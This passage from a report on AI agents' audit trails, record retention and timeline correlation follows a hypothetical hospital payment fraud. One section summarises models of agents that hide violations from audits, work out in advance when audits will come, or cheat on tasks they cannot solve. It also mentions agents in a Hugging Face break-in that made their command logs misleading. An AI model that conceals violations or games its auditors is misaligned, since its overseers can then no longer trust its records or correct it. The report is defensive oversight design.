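They also cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a proposal for auditing private records, uses hashes and signatures to detect altered items but says that finding omitted ones requires external evidence. For the hospital, that evidence could be the bank statement.

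A genuine record can also cover only part of what it appears to cover. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a service that computed hashes of web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the content it had read was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the limit of its software. The hashes were correct, but they were hashes of incomplete pages. Similarly, if a harness cuts off long emails, its record of a message could be unaltered and still lack the last paragraph.

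Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to show whether the observation finished, which set of items it came from, and what the software left out and why. An auditor could then draw conclusions only about what the record covers. This information could be wrong, but it would give the auditor something specific to check.

### Audit trails in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have long had to protect their electronic records, because a regulator can't retest every batch and must rely on the company's data. Since 1997, the US regulation 21 CFR Part 11 has governed electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. The regulation, as reproduced in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that "independently record" when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry,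 and the company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record.

The industry sums up the qualities of good data as ALCOA. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a guidance document on good manufacturing practice, spells this out as attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate. Several of its recommendations would suit an agent's log:

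- The system administrator should be independent of the people responsible for the records' content.
- Laboratory software should save data after each step instead of at the end of a series. An agent's harness should likewise save each tool call as it happens.
- Aborted tests belong in the audit trail too. For the invoice agent, these would include a payment that it tried to make and the platform rejected.
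- A printout can't replace a data file that a reviewer would need to reprocess. A PDF summary of an agent's run has the same weakness, because an auditor can't use it to recompute the hashes or rerun the agent.

Some of the records at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, were false from the start. To establish a drug's shelf life, a manufacturer stores samples and tests them at set intervals over months or years. Ranbaxy tested some batches weeks or months after the dates it reported to the FDA. It also ran some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. Dinesh Thakur, a former executive, alerted the authorities. In May 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including making false statements to the FDA, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

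A hash chain would have preserved Ranbaxy's false dates just as it would have preserved true ones. A timestamp from the testing instrument could have contradicted them, provided the people reporting the results couldn't change the instrument's clock or files.

At Ava, a drug manufacturer in Illinois, laboratory analysts did have that kind of control. FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026), a warning letter from April, reports that they shared a username and password for equipment that tests for impurities, and had administrator rights to modify and delete data. Inspectors found deleted test sequences in the computer's recycle bin.

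The audit trail of another instrument showed no activity from September 23 to 30, 2025. The inspectors could find this gap only because the laboratory also kept a usage log, which showed that staff had tested drugs on the instrument that week. An analyst told the inspectors that the system often crashed, but the letter doesn't establish whether a crash, a setting or a person caused the gap.

The inspectors also found tests that analysts called "trial injections". In one case, two trial results fell outside the permitted range. The analyst then repeated the test and reported a result within the range. Nobody reported or investigated the failures. Ava replied that an employee had broken its rules by deleting files, and that a software update had let users bypass access restrictions. The FDA judged the response inadequate, partly because Ava hadn't assessed all its record systems.

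An agent could produce the same pattern without deleting anything. If it ran a fraud check on the new bank details three times and saved only the result that passed, the log would contain a genuine but misleading result. The hospital would need the fraud-checking service's own log to find the other two checks.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

The UK Post Office's Horizon scandal shows the harm that can follow when one side controls the records and a court trusts them. Starting in 1999, the technology company Fujitsu built and ran the Horizon accounting system for Post Office branches. Many branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people who had to cover certain shortfalls. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded repayment and prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that drew on Horizon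 data, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought.

Horizon's figures were often the main evidence that any money was missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. A subpostmaster could see the branch's reports, but couldn't search Fujitsu's audit data or its list of known faults.

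In December 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the early version, an inserted transaction could look as if it came from the branch. The Post Office had denied for years that such remote changes were possible.

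Until 2015, Fujitsu's logs of this access showed when staff with special privileges logged on and off, but not what they changed. This makes it hard to tell how many disputed shortfalls involved remote changes and how many came from bugs alone.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose problems to defendants. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own.

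The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to the victims and their compensation, and leaves the causes of the scandal for later. The chair, Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early system could make errors, but the Post Office still maintained that its data was always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

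Tamper-evident logs would have solved only part of this problem. If Fujitsu had been required to publish hashes of the log, a subpostmaster's expert could have detected a later edit or deletion. But a wrong figure that a bug had originally recorded would have passed every check. A transaction that Fujitsu staff inserted would also have passed, because a hash chain accepts any new entry. Exposing such insertions would have required each branch to sign its transactions with a key that Fujitsu didn't hold.

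A hospital clerk could be in a subpostmaster's position. If the agent used her login and the hospital accused her of changing the bank details, the hospital and its vendors would hold nearly all the evidence. She would need access to the trace and a way to check it without relying on the hospital or its vendors.

### How audits can encourage concealment

An agent that expects an audit may respond by hiding what it does. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to work out when audits prevent violations and when they mainly encourage concealment. In the model, an agent chooses either an authorized or an unauthorized action. If it chooses the unauthorized one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it.

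More frequent audits deter some violations, but they also give agents that still commit violations more reason to conceal them, so the chance of catching such an agent can fall.

Suppose, for example, that an agent's training awards it 10 points for a violation, deducts 100 points if an audit finds the violation, and gives it nothing for complying. Concealing a violation lowers the agent's score by 5 points and leaves enough evidence for an audit to find only one concealed violation in ten.

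| Chance of an audit | Expected points, open violation | Expected points, hidden violation | Agent's best choice | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 4.5 | Violate openly | 5% |
| 20% | −10 | 3 | Violate and hide it | 2% |
| 60% | −50 | −1 | Comply | No violation |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% makes the agent less likely to be caught. A larger fine would help, since at 1,000 points the agent would comply at any audit rate above 5%. But if concealment erased all the evidence for the same 5 points, a hidden violation would always be worth 5 points, regardless of the fine or the audit rate.

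Gans and Holden prove this more generally. Rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold: evidence of the violation survives concealment, the agent can't learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. If an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, no penalty or audit rate deters every type. The organization then has to improve the evidence, make violations less rewarding, make concealment harder, or increase what the agent loses by it. Keeping a log where the agent can't reach it is one way to improve the evidence.

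The second condition matters because an agent that can predict audits can avoid the fine. Suppose the agent in the example can spend 2 points to find out whether an audit is coming, and violates only when none is. At an audit rate of 5%, it expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 points. Its expected gain stays positive until the audit rate reaches 80%, and a larger fine wouldn't lower that threshold. The hospital should therefore choose which payments to review only after it has published the hash covering them.

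The organization under audit can also cheat by secretly repeating the draw until the sample misses the bad record. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* calculates that if a single draw has a 10% chance of finding the bad record, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain to deter cheating. With five secret attempts, it must be at least 99,999 times the gain.

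Gans and Holden apply their model to the Hugging Face break-in, in which some agents found ways to make a record of their commands misleading, but evidence of the main violation survived. In Gans and Holden's analysis, the other two conditions failed. The agents expected disqualification at worst, so on a task they couldn't otherwise solve, an unauthorized attempt was never worse for them than stopping. The grading method was also fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about. Better records alone would not have removed either incentive.

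One remedy is to reward an agent for stopping. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. After developers add a penalty for cheating, honest work prevails on tasks the agent can solve, but concealed cheating prevails on tasks it can't. Accurate reports that a task is impossible prevail only if the reward for them is high enough. The hospital could apply this by giving its agent as much credit for reporting "I could not verify these bank details" as for completing a payment.

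Both models assume that an agent responds to rewards in a particular way, and Gans and Holden caution that a stated penalty need not change an agent's ranking of actions. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested audits while training language models and found that, for the same expected fine, frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Auditing 2% of outputs with a fine of 50 scored 0.672 on one measure, barely above the 0.666 without audits, although it halved the measured "capture" of the reward, from 0.41 to 0.20. The rare audits did worse partly because a few heavily fined examples dominated each training update. A severe penalty may therefore be a poor substitute for frequent audits even when the evidence is secure.

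### Grading the independence of an audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading three aspects of an auditor's independence from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. They argue that the traditional practice of classing auditors as either independent or not is too crude for AI agents. The evidence grades build on one another.

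| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, the operator or the provider |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle tree, with roots that an outside witness holds | The provider, by inventing a record before it enters the tree |
| 3 | Records from protected hardware that can prove which code it ran | Someone who compromises the hardware's own security |

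An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because an attacker needs only one weak point. A regulator's auditor would score 0 if it relied on what the agent reported about itself. The EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't require tamper-evident records. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a company could therefore comply with logs that its operator can rewrite.

Their example is an agent that checks invoices against orders and deliveries. In one version, an internal team audits it with a second agent built on the same family of models, using the provider's logs. This audit scores 0, because whatever deceived the first agent may well deceive the second. It also can't detect whether the operator has rewritten the log. In another version, an outside firm uses a different vendor's model, a fixed set of matching rules and evidence of grade 3. That audit scores 2 and can detect a rewritten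 log.

In this example, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate from values they chose, not from an experiment, that the internal audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They assume that an internal team has a 60% chance of reporting a problem it finds, and that 90% of the first agent's misses come from weaknesses the second agent shares. With other plausible values, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. No one has yet measured such an audit on a deployed agent.

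Audits with the same overall grade can also perform very differently. In the model, audits with an overall grade of 1 detect anywhere from 0% to 51.6% of faults in the worst case, and some audits that fail the proposed minimum for high-risk systems outperform one that just meets it. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat their minimum grades as placeholders and want auditors to publish all three scores.

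The evidence score is more useful to the hospital than the overall grade, because it depends on the weakest record needed for a given conclusion. Suppose the hospital's harness log has a witnessed Merkle tree, but an administrator can still edit the approval queue's history. The hospital could claim grade 2 for a finding about what the agent sent to the payment platform, but only grade 1 for a finding that nobody approved the payment.

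## Retention: how long records are kept and who can delete them

A log that nobody can alter is no help on day 75 if its owner deleted it on day 30. An investigator can use a record only if its retention period, the time for which someone keeps it before deletion, covers two delays:

retention period ≥ time until someone notices the problem + time until a legal hold takes effect

A legal hold is an order to stop deleting records that an investigation or lawsuit may require. Suppose the hospital's lawyers need 10 days after it notices the loss to find the relevant systems and have deletion switched off in each. Records from the day of the payment then have to last at least 85 days. A model provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted its log 45 days before the hospital noticed the loss, so the hospital couldn't use it to reconstruct the run.

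Some of the evidence may be older than the payment. If the agent took the account number from a note it had saved 20 days earlier, the trace of the run in which it saved the note has to last 105 days.

The average delay before a problem is discovered is a poor guide to how long records should be kept, because some problems stay hidden for much longer than others. At Memorial Healthcare System, someone misused a former employee's login for a year. Logs kept for 90 days would have covered only the last quarter of that year, even if Memorial had acted on the day the misuse ended, and logs kept for the EU AI Act's six-month minimum would have covered half of it.

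### What model providers keep

Model providers keep customers' text partly to detect misuse of their models, and they choose retention periods that suit that purpose. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm, but these exceptions don't include a customer's wish to investigate a payment.

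Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for text sent through the company's API. Its current developer documentation, *API and data retention*, states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for "Covered Models", which require 30 days of retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among these. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a retention period of 55 days for the Gemini API.

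Among business cloud services, Google Cloud may log prompts that its safety software flags as suspicious and keep them for up to 90 days, but by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement. Microsoft may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs for review when its software detects signs of abuse.

| Service | Usual retention of prompts and outputs | What the hospital might find on day 75 |
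|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, ordinary model calls | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some calls also store the response for at least 30 days | Probably nothing |
| OpenAI API, agent sessions | Until the customer deletes the session | The session |
| Anthropic API, ordinary model calls | No more than 30 days | Nothing, unless Anthropic flagged the content |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Until the customer deletes the transcript | The transcript |
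| Gemini API | 55 days | Nothing, unless the hospital saved the log in a dataset |
| Google Cloud, Google's standard models | Up to 90 days, for suspicious prompts only | Probably nothing |

If Anthropic's safety software flags a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years. That probably wouldn't help the hospital, because a payment to a regular supplier doesn't look like misuse of a model. The provider also keeps its abuse logs to enforce its own rules, and a customer may not be able to get a copy.

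Approved OpenAI customers can ask for zero data retention, under which OpenAI leaves their content out of its abuse logs and doesn't store responses for later retrieval. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement, in which it stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer. Neither arrangement covers every feature. OpenAI stores agent sessions until the customer deletes them, even if the customer has zero retention for its other calls. Content can also pass to other companies during a run, such as the operator of an outside tool server. Under OpenAI's terms, those companies' own policies then apply.

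The hospital should keep its own trace whatever the provider's terms, and it can do so even if the provider retains nothing. Some cloud services can save this copy automatically, but the customer may have to turn the feature on. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the setting that copies requests and responses into the customer's own database is off by default. The Gemini API now logs many calls for the developer by default, but according to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, these logs also expire after a maximum of 55 days. A developer can shorten that to 7, 14 or 28 days, or save selected logs in a dataset with no set time limit. Unless someone saves the trace of the fraudulent payment before day 55, it will be deleted 20 days before the hospital looks for it.

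### Retention schedules

A retention schedule is a list of the types of record an organization holds, with rules for how long to keep each one and how to dispose of it. A schedule for the hospital's agents might look like this, with periods chosen for illustration:

| Class of record | Trigger | Period | Owner | Disposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and approvals | Final payment of the invoice | 6 years | Finance | Automatic deletion |
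| Basic record of each run | End of the run | 6 years | Compliance | Automatic deletion |
| Full trace of a run that paid money or changed bank details | End of the run | 6 years | Compliance | Destruction of the encryption key |
| Full trace of any other run | End of the run | 180 days | Compliance | Destruction of the encryption key |
| System prompts, tool settings and permissions | Last day in use | 6 years | IT | Deletion after compliance approves |

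The trigger is the event that starts the retention period. For a payment, this can be the payment date, but for a system prompt the creation date is too early. Suppose the hospital writes a prompt in January 2026, uses it until December 2027 and keeps prompts for two years from creation. It would delete the prompt in January 2028, weeks after the last run that used it, and could no longer tell what instructions the agent followed in December.

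On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the organization's owner can set a custom retention period for chats, with a minimum of 30 days. The owner alone could therefore erase old chats by shortening the period. Anthropic warns that data past its period is permanently lost, and that although deletion can take a few days, customers shouldn't rely on that delay to reverse a change. The hospital could require a second person to approve any change to the period, and have its software notify the compliance department a week before the change takes effect.

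The schedule also has to cover temporary storage. Agents often work inside a container, an isolated workspace that exists only for the run. OpenAI deletes the data in its hosted containers when they expire. If the invoice agent writes a script there to make its payments, the hospital needs to copy the script out before the container expires so that it can keep it for the full six years.

### Putting records on hold

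In US civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when an organization can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information and nobody can restore or replace it. The court can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost information was unfavorable, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. If the hospital's software deletes a trace on day 30 under an ordinary schedule, before anyone suspects fraud, the hospital has probably not broken this rule, even though the evidence is lost.

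The hospital's hold on day 75 would involve several steps:

1. Lawyers define what it covers: the supplier, the invoice agent's runs since the email arrived, the relevant approvals, and any earlier runs whose saved notes the agent could have read.
2. Each system's administrator suspends deletion for those records.
3. The hospital writes to the outside companies that run its harness, email and payment platform, since its own settings may not control their deletion.
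4. A few days later, someone searches each system for a record that was due for deletion, to confirm that the hold works.
5. When the dispute ends, the lawyers lift the hold and the ordinary schedule resumes.

The second step is easy to get wrong when records depend on one another. If each trace records the payment policy only as a hash and the text is kept in a shared store, a hold on the trace alone would still allow the text to be deleted. A hold on an encrypted trace also has to cover the key.

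Losey says organizations should also preserve the human decisions made during an incident and the work of any AI model that helped reconstruct it. He warns that organizations that wait for a lawsuit before looking may find that their main evidence was in the memory of a short-lived system and expired on schedule.

### The rule for brokerage firms

US brokerage firms have some of the most detailed retention duties, under SEC Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*). They must keep ledgers and daily trade records for six years, and many other records, including business communications, for three. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. The three-year records also include banking documents such as cash reconciliations, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2022). If the hospital were a brokerage firm, it would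 have to keep the bank reconciliation that exposed its loss for at least three years.

For decades, firms that kept these records electronically had to use WORM storage ("write once, read many"), which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record before its period ends. Amendments that the SEC published in the Federal Register (2022) let firms choose between WORM and an audit-trail alternative. Under the alternative, a firm can change a record, but its system must log:

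- every modification and deletion
- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted the record
- the identity of the person who did it, where applicable
- whatever else is needed to recreate the original

Suppose an agent corrects a customer's address in a record the rule covers. With WORM storage, the firm would save the corrected record separately and keep the original. Under the audit-trail alternative, the system could update the record in place, provided it kept the old address and logged the change. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) describes this alternative as a way to account for two decades of advances in recordkeeping technology. It suits databases that staff or agents update all day, but an administrator who could edit both the record and its audit trail could hide a change that WORM storage would have blocked.

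Under either option, a firm has to work out from the existing rules which of an agent's outputs it must keep, because there is no retention rule specific to AI. An email that an agent sends to a customer about a trade is a business communication, so the firm must keep it for three years. The 40 intermediate steps behind the email are harder to classify, because many of them never left the firm's software and some were drafts.

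FINRA has been more specific about supervision. According to PYMNTS, FINRA asks firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 to address the reliability of the model and the privacy and integrity of the data if they use generative AI to supervise staff, for example by reviewing their email. FINRA made generative AI a separate area of focus in its 2026 oversight report, where it also suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version ran and when. These records would give an investigator much of what the hospital needs, but FINRA only suggests keeping them and sets no minimum period.

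### JPMorgan's deleted messages

A firm can set the right retention period and still delete records early. In 2016, JPMorgan's brokerage arm, J.P. Morgan Securities, began a project to delete messages it no longer had to keep, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC fines JPMorgan $4 million for deleting electronic communications* (2023). The project concerned records from the 1970s and 1980s, but in 2019 employees also deleted messages from early 2018, as PLANADVISER's *J.P. Morgan Fined $4M for Recordkeeping and Outsourcing Failures* reports. The firm should have kept those messages for 36 months. The SEC counted about 47 million deleted messages from about 8,700 mailboxes, dated January 1 to April 23, 2018, according to NYU Law's *J.P. Morgan Securities LLC*.

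The firm believed that nobody could permanently delete messages that recent. Its archiving vendor had assured it in writing that a code on the messages would preserve them for 36 months. JD Supra reports that this was untrue for email addresses in the "Chase" domain. The firm discovered the problem in October 2019 and told the SEC in January 2020, according to NBC Chicago.

By then, the messages were beyond recovery, and the firm couldn't produce documents that investigators had requested in eight SEC investigations and four by other regulators. The SEC called the effect on those investigations "unknown – and unknowable", as quoted in Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges*.

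The vendor failed to apply the code and gave a false assurance. The firm's own employees ran the deletion, and the firm relied on the assurance without confirming that the code was in place everywhere. The firm was legally responsible for keeping the messages, and in June 2023 the SEC fined it $4 million. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. It has since applied its own 36-month code to its messages. The Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Penalizes JPMorgan for Deleting Electronic Communications* concludes that firms remain responsible for what their vendors do.

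A deployer can test such an assurance without risking real records. The hospital could put a dummy trace in every storage area that its harness vendor uses, give each one the same settings as the real traces, and try to delete it. The test has to cover every area because a vendor may miss just one, as JPMorgan's did when it left the code off a single domain.

### Federal records and the Army's missing reports

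Under the Federal Records Act, a US federal agency may destroy records only under a retention schedule that the National Archives has approved. Information counts as a federal record because of what it documents, whatever its form, so an AI agent's prompts, outputs and logs can count as records.

Under the Archives' general schedules, how long a record must be kept depends on how it is classified. If the hospital were a federal one, it would have to keep the payment record for six years after final payment and cybersecurity event logs for 30 months, but it could delete intermediate files as soon as it no longer needed them for its work. An agent's trace could arguably belong to any of these classes. If the hospital treated traces as intermediate files, it could delete them within a week, and nobody could then explain the payment record it has to keep for six years.

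A retention schedule also achieves nothing if nobody creates or collects the records. In November 2012, ProPublica and The Seattle Times reported that many US Army units had lost or never kept field records from Iraq and Afghanistan, such as reports written after combat and daily accounts of a unit's operations. At least 15 brigades that served in Iraq between 2003 and 2008 and at least five that served in Afghanistan had no such records on hand. Some units had wiped their computers' hard drives before going home.

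Veterans sometimes need field records to support a claim for disability benefits. Christopher DeLara, who served in Iraq, remembered seeing a friend bleed to death and firing at a boy who had attacked his convoy. The Army could find no field records of these events. He fought for five years until a judge accepted the testimony of an officer from his unit. It isn't clear how many other claims failed or stalled for the same reason. In 2010, the Department of Veterans Affairs reduced its dependence on such records. It began to accept a veteran's own account in many claims for post-traumatic stress disorder, provided a psychiatrist or psychologist employed or contracted by the department confirmed that the account supported the diagnosis.

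In July 2013, the Army acknowledged the gap, and its secretary, John McHugh, ordered all commands to search for surviving records and took steps to clarify who was responsible for wartime recordkeeping. The search could recover copies that people had kept on other computers, but not reports that nobody had written or whose only copy was on a wiped drive.

DeLara could use a witness in place of the missing records because an officer had been there and remembered. No one watched the hospital's agent make its payment, so once its trace is gone, the hospital can question only the people who set up the agent and those who approved its requests.

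### The case against keeping everything

Traces can contain a great deal of sensitive information, so keeping them all forever would create privacy problems, even though it would be the simplest response to these failures. An agent that edits medical records may read a patient's whole history to change one prescription, and the trace then holds a second copy of that history. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data in identifiable form no longer than they need it for their purposes. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions that include legal duties and legal claims. The chance that an auditor might one day want the traces is a weak reason to keep every patient's history indefinitely.

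A store of traces is also a target for thieves because it brings together material that the original systems keep apart. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported it, but anyone who had found it earlier could have read users' conversations and possibly used the keys to reach other systems.

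Traces also record the people who work with agents. The hospital's approval queue shows how long each clerk takes to answer a request, and the prompts show which questions a clerk had to ask. A manager could use six years of this data to rank staff, although the hospital collected it to investigate payments. Clerks who expect that may stop asking the agent questions, or move their work to personal accounts that the hospital doesn't log.

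A court can also order an organization to keep records that another party wants as evidence. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT conversations that might contain reproductions of those articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, as well as API data that normally expired after 30 days. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, nor did it affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

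OpenAI objected that the order overrode its promises to users who weren't part of the dispute. In October 2025, the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers identified. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Users who deleted a conversation in the summer of 2025 couldn't have known how long it would be kept or who might read it.

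Businesses have raised a similar objection to retention by AI providers. Anthropic introduced its 30-day requirement in June 2026 because some attacks become visible only across many requests, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. Many customers in regulated industries found the requirement hard to accept. OpenAI, by contrast, announced a way in August to look for such patterns without keeping customers' data itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

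Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to let customers hold the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's software sends any alerts to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that gives OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

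This arrangement gives the hospital both control over retention and responsibility for it. The hospital would have to pay for the storage, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, and make sure the data lasts beyond day 85. If the provider keeps no copy, nobody can compare the hospital's trace with the provider's, so the hospital has more reason to send hashes of its log to an outside auditor.

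### Keeping less without losing the evidence

Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete traces. Suppose a group of hospitals runs agents 10,000 times a day, and each full trace is 2 megabytes. That comes to 20 gigabytes a day, 7.3 terabytes a year and 43.8 terabytes over six years. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all six years of traces would cost $876 a month. Searching the traces, protecting them and responding to legal demands for them would probably cost far more.

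Tiered retention reduces the amount of sensitive text by keeping different parts of the trail for different periods. Suppose the basic record of a run takes up 20 kilobytes, and 500 of the 10,000 daily runs pay money or change bank details. With the periods in the schedule above, the group would store:

| Tier | Period | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic record of every run | 6 years | 0.44 TB |
| Full trace of every run | First 180 days | 3.6 TB |
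| Full trace of the 500 higher-risk runs | From day 181 to the end of year 6 | 2.01 TB |
| Total | | 6.05 TB |

The total is about 14% of 43.8 TB. A thief could steal about 2.8 million full traces, down from 21.9 million. The full trace of the hospital's fraudulent payment would be kept for six years because it moved money.

The weakness is that someone has to choose the higher-risk runs in advance. Suppose an agent that answers suppliers' questions reveals which employee approves changes of bank details, and a thief uses that name in an email eight months later. The run involved no payments or changes, so its full trace would have been deleted by then. The basic record would still show that the conversation took place and which supplier it concerned, but not what the agent revealed.

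Redaction, which removes or masks sensitive details, can make the remaining text safer. But software that masks anything that looks like a bank account or telephone number would also remove the two details the hospital most needs from the fraudulent email. A better approach is to give staff a redacted copy for everyday work and keep the original encrypted until an investigation requires it.

The hospital can also use encryption to delete data from append-only storage. It encrypts each trace with a different key and keeps the keys in a separate system. When a trace's retention period ends, the hospital destroys its key, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. The encrypted text stays in place, so the hash chain remains valid. If the log also contains a hash of the unencrypted text, the hospital should add a long random value to the text before hashing it and destroy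 that value with the key. This stops anyone from recovering a short entry, such as an account number, by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

The people who read the logs also need oversight. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read the conversations it retains for its Covered Models, and records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress. Microsoft's reviewers look up individual requests by ID and need a manager's approval, which lasts only as long as they need access. The hospital could apply both practices to its traces and require a case number for each search. If a manager searched for a clerk's name with no open investigation, the access log would show it.

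Deletions also need to be recorded. Each time the hospital's software deletes a batch of traces, it can log the dates they covered, how many there were, the rule that applied and the person responsible for that rule. An investigator who finds no trace for the day of the payment could then tell whether the software deleted it on schedule or someone removed it early.

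## Correlation: joining records from separate systems into one timeline

Even if every system kept its records until day 75, the hospital would have several logs, each with its own clock, format and numbering. Correlation means joining them into one account of what happened and in what order.

### Building the timeline

An investigator would work in five steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. The investigator copies each log, records the copy's hash and works on a second copy, so that a mistake in the analysis can't damage the original.
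2. Convert all times to one standard, usually UTC, and keep the original time beside the converted one. The conversion has to use the offset from the day of the event. If the clocks changed for winter between the payment and day 75, the current offset would put every event an hour out.
3. Match entries about the same email, run or payment, preferably by an identifier that both systems recorded.
4. Put the events in order.
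5. Mark gaps and conflicts, such as a missing approval or two times that don't fit together.

For the hospital's payment, the result might look like this:

| Event | System | Time in the log | Time in UTC | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | Email system | 03:52:40 (UTC−5) | 08:52:40 | Message 771 |
| Agent opens the email | Harness | 09:10:05 (UTC) | 09:10:05 | Message 771, run 2208 |
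| Bank details change | Supplier database | 04:14:11 (UTC−5) | 09:14:11 | Run 2208 |
| Agent sends the payment call | Harness | 09:16:02.140 (UTC) | 09:16:02.140 | Run 2208, event 14 |
| Platform accepts the payment | Payment platform | 10:16:02.095 (UTC+1) | 09:16:02.095 | Run 2208, payment 90317 |

No identifier appears in all five rows. Only the second row has both the message number and the run number, so it connects the email to everything else. The table contains no approval, and the platform seems to have accepted the payment 45 milliseconds before the agent sent it.

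### Passing a trace identifier with each call

The run number reaches the other systems' logs only if the harness sends it with each tool call and the target system stores it. W3C's Trace Context standard defines a common format for this. Each request carries a trace ID, which stays the same for the whole run, and the ID of the step that sent the request. The receiving system gives its own step a new ID and records the sender's as the "parent". With the IDs shortened, the payment would leave this chain:

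```
trace 4f2a   step 01   parent --   run starts                harness
trace 4f2a   step 0e   parent 01   pay invoice               harness
trace 4f2a   step 7c   parent 0e   request to the platform   tool server
trace 4f2a   step b3   parent 7c   payment accepted          payment platform
```

The investigator can use these IDs to find every entry for the run with one search, see which step led to which, and spot some gaps. For example, if the tool server's log is missing, the platform's entry still has step 7c as its parent, so the investigator knows that a step between the harness and the platform left no record.

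If an older payment platform ignores the trace ID, the hospital can put the run number in a field that the platform keeps, such as the payment reference. The link between records also breaks when work passes through something that doesn't carry the ID, such as a payment file that another program sends overnight.

A trace ID doesn't prove identity, because any program that sees one can copy it. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents noticed the same weakness in the names on the agents' message board and warned that "authenticated names can be posted by anyone", Losey reports. An investigator can use the trace ID to find related entries, but needs the access records to establish who made them.

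### Matching without a shared identifier

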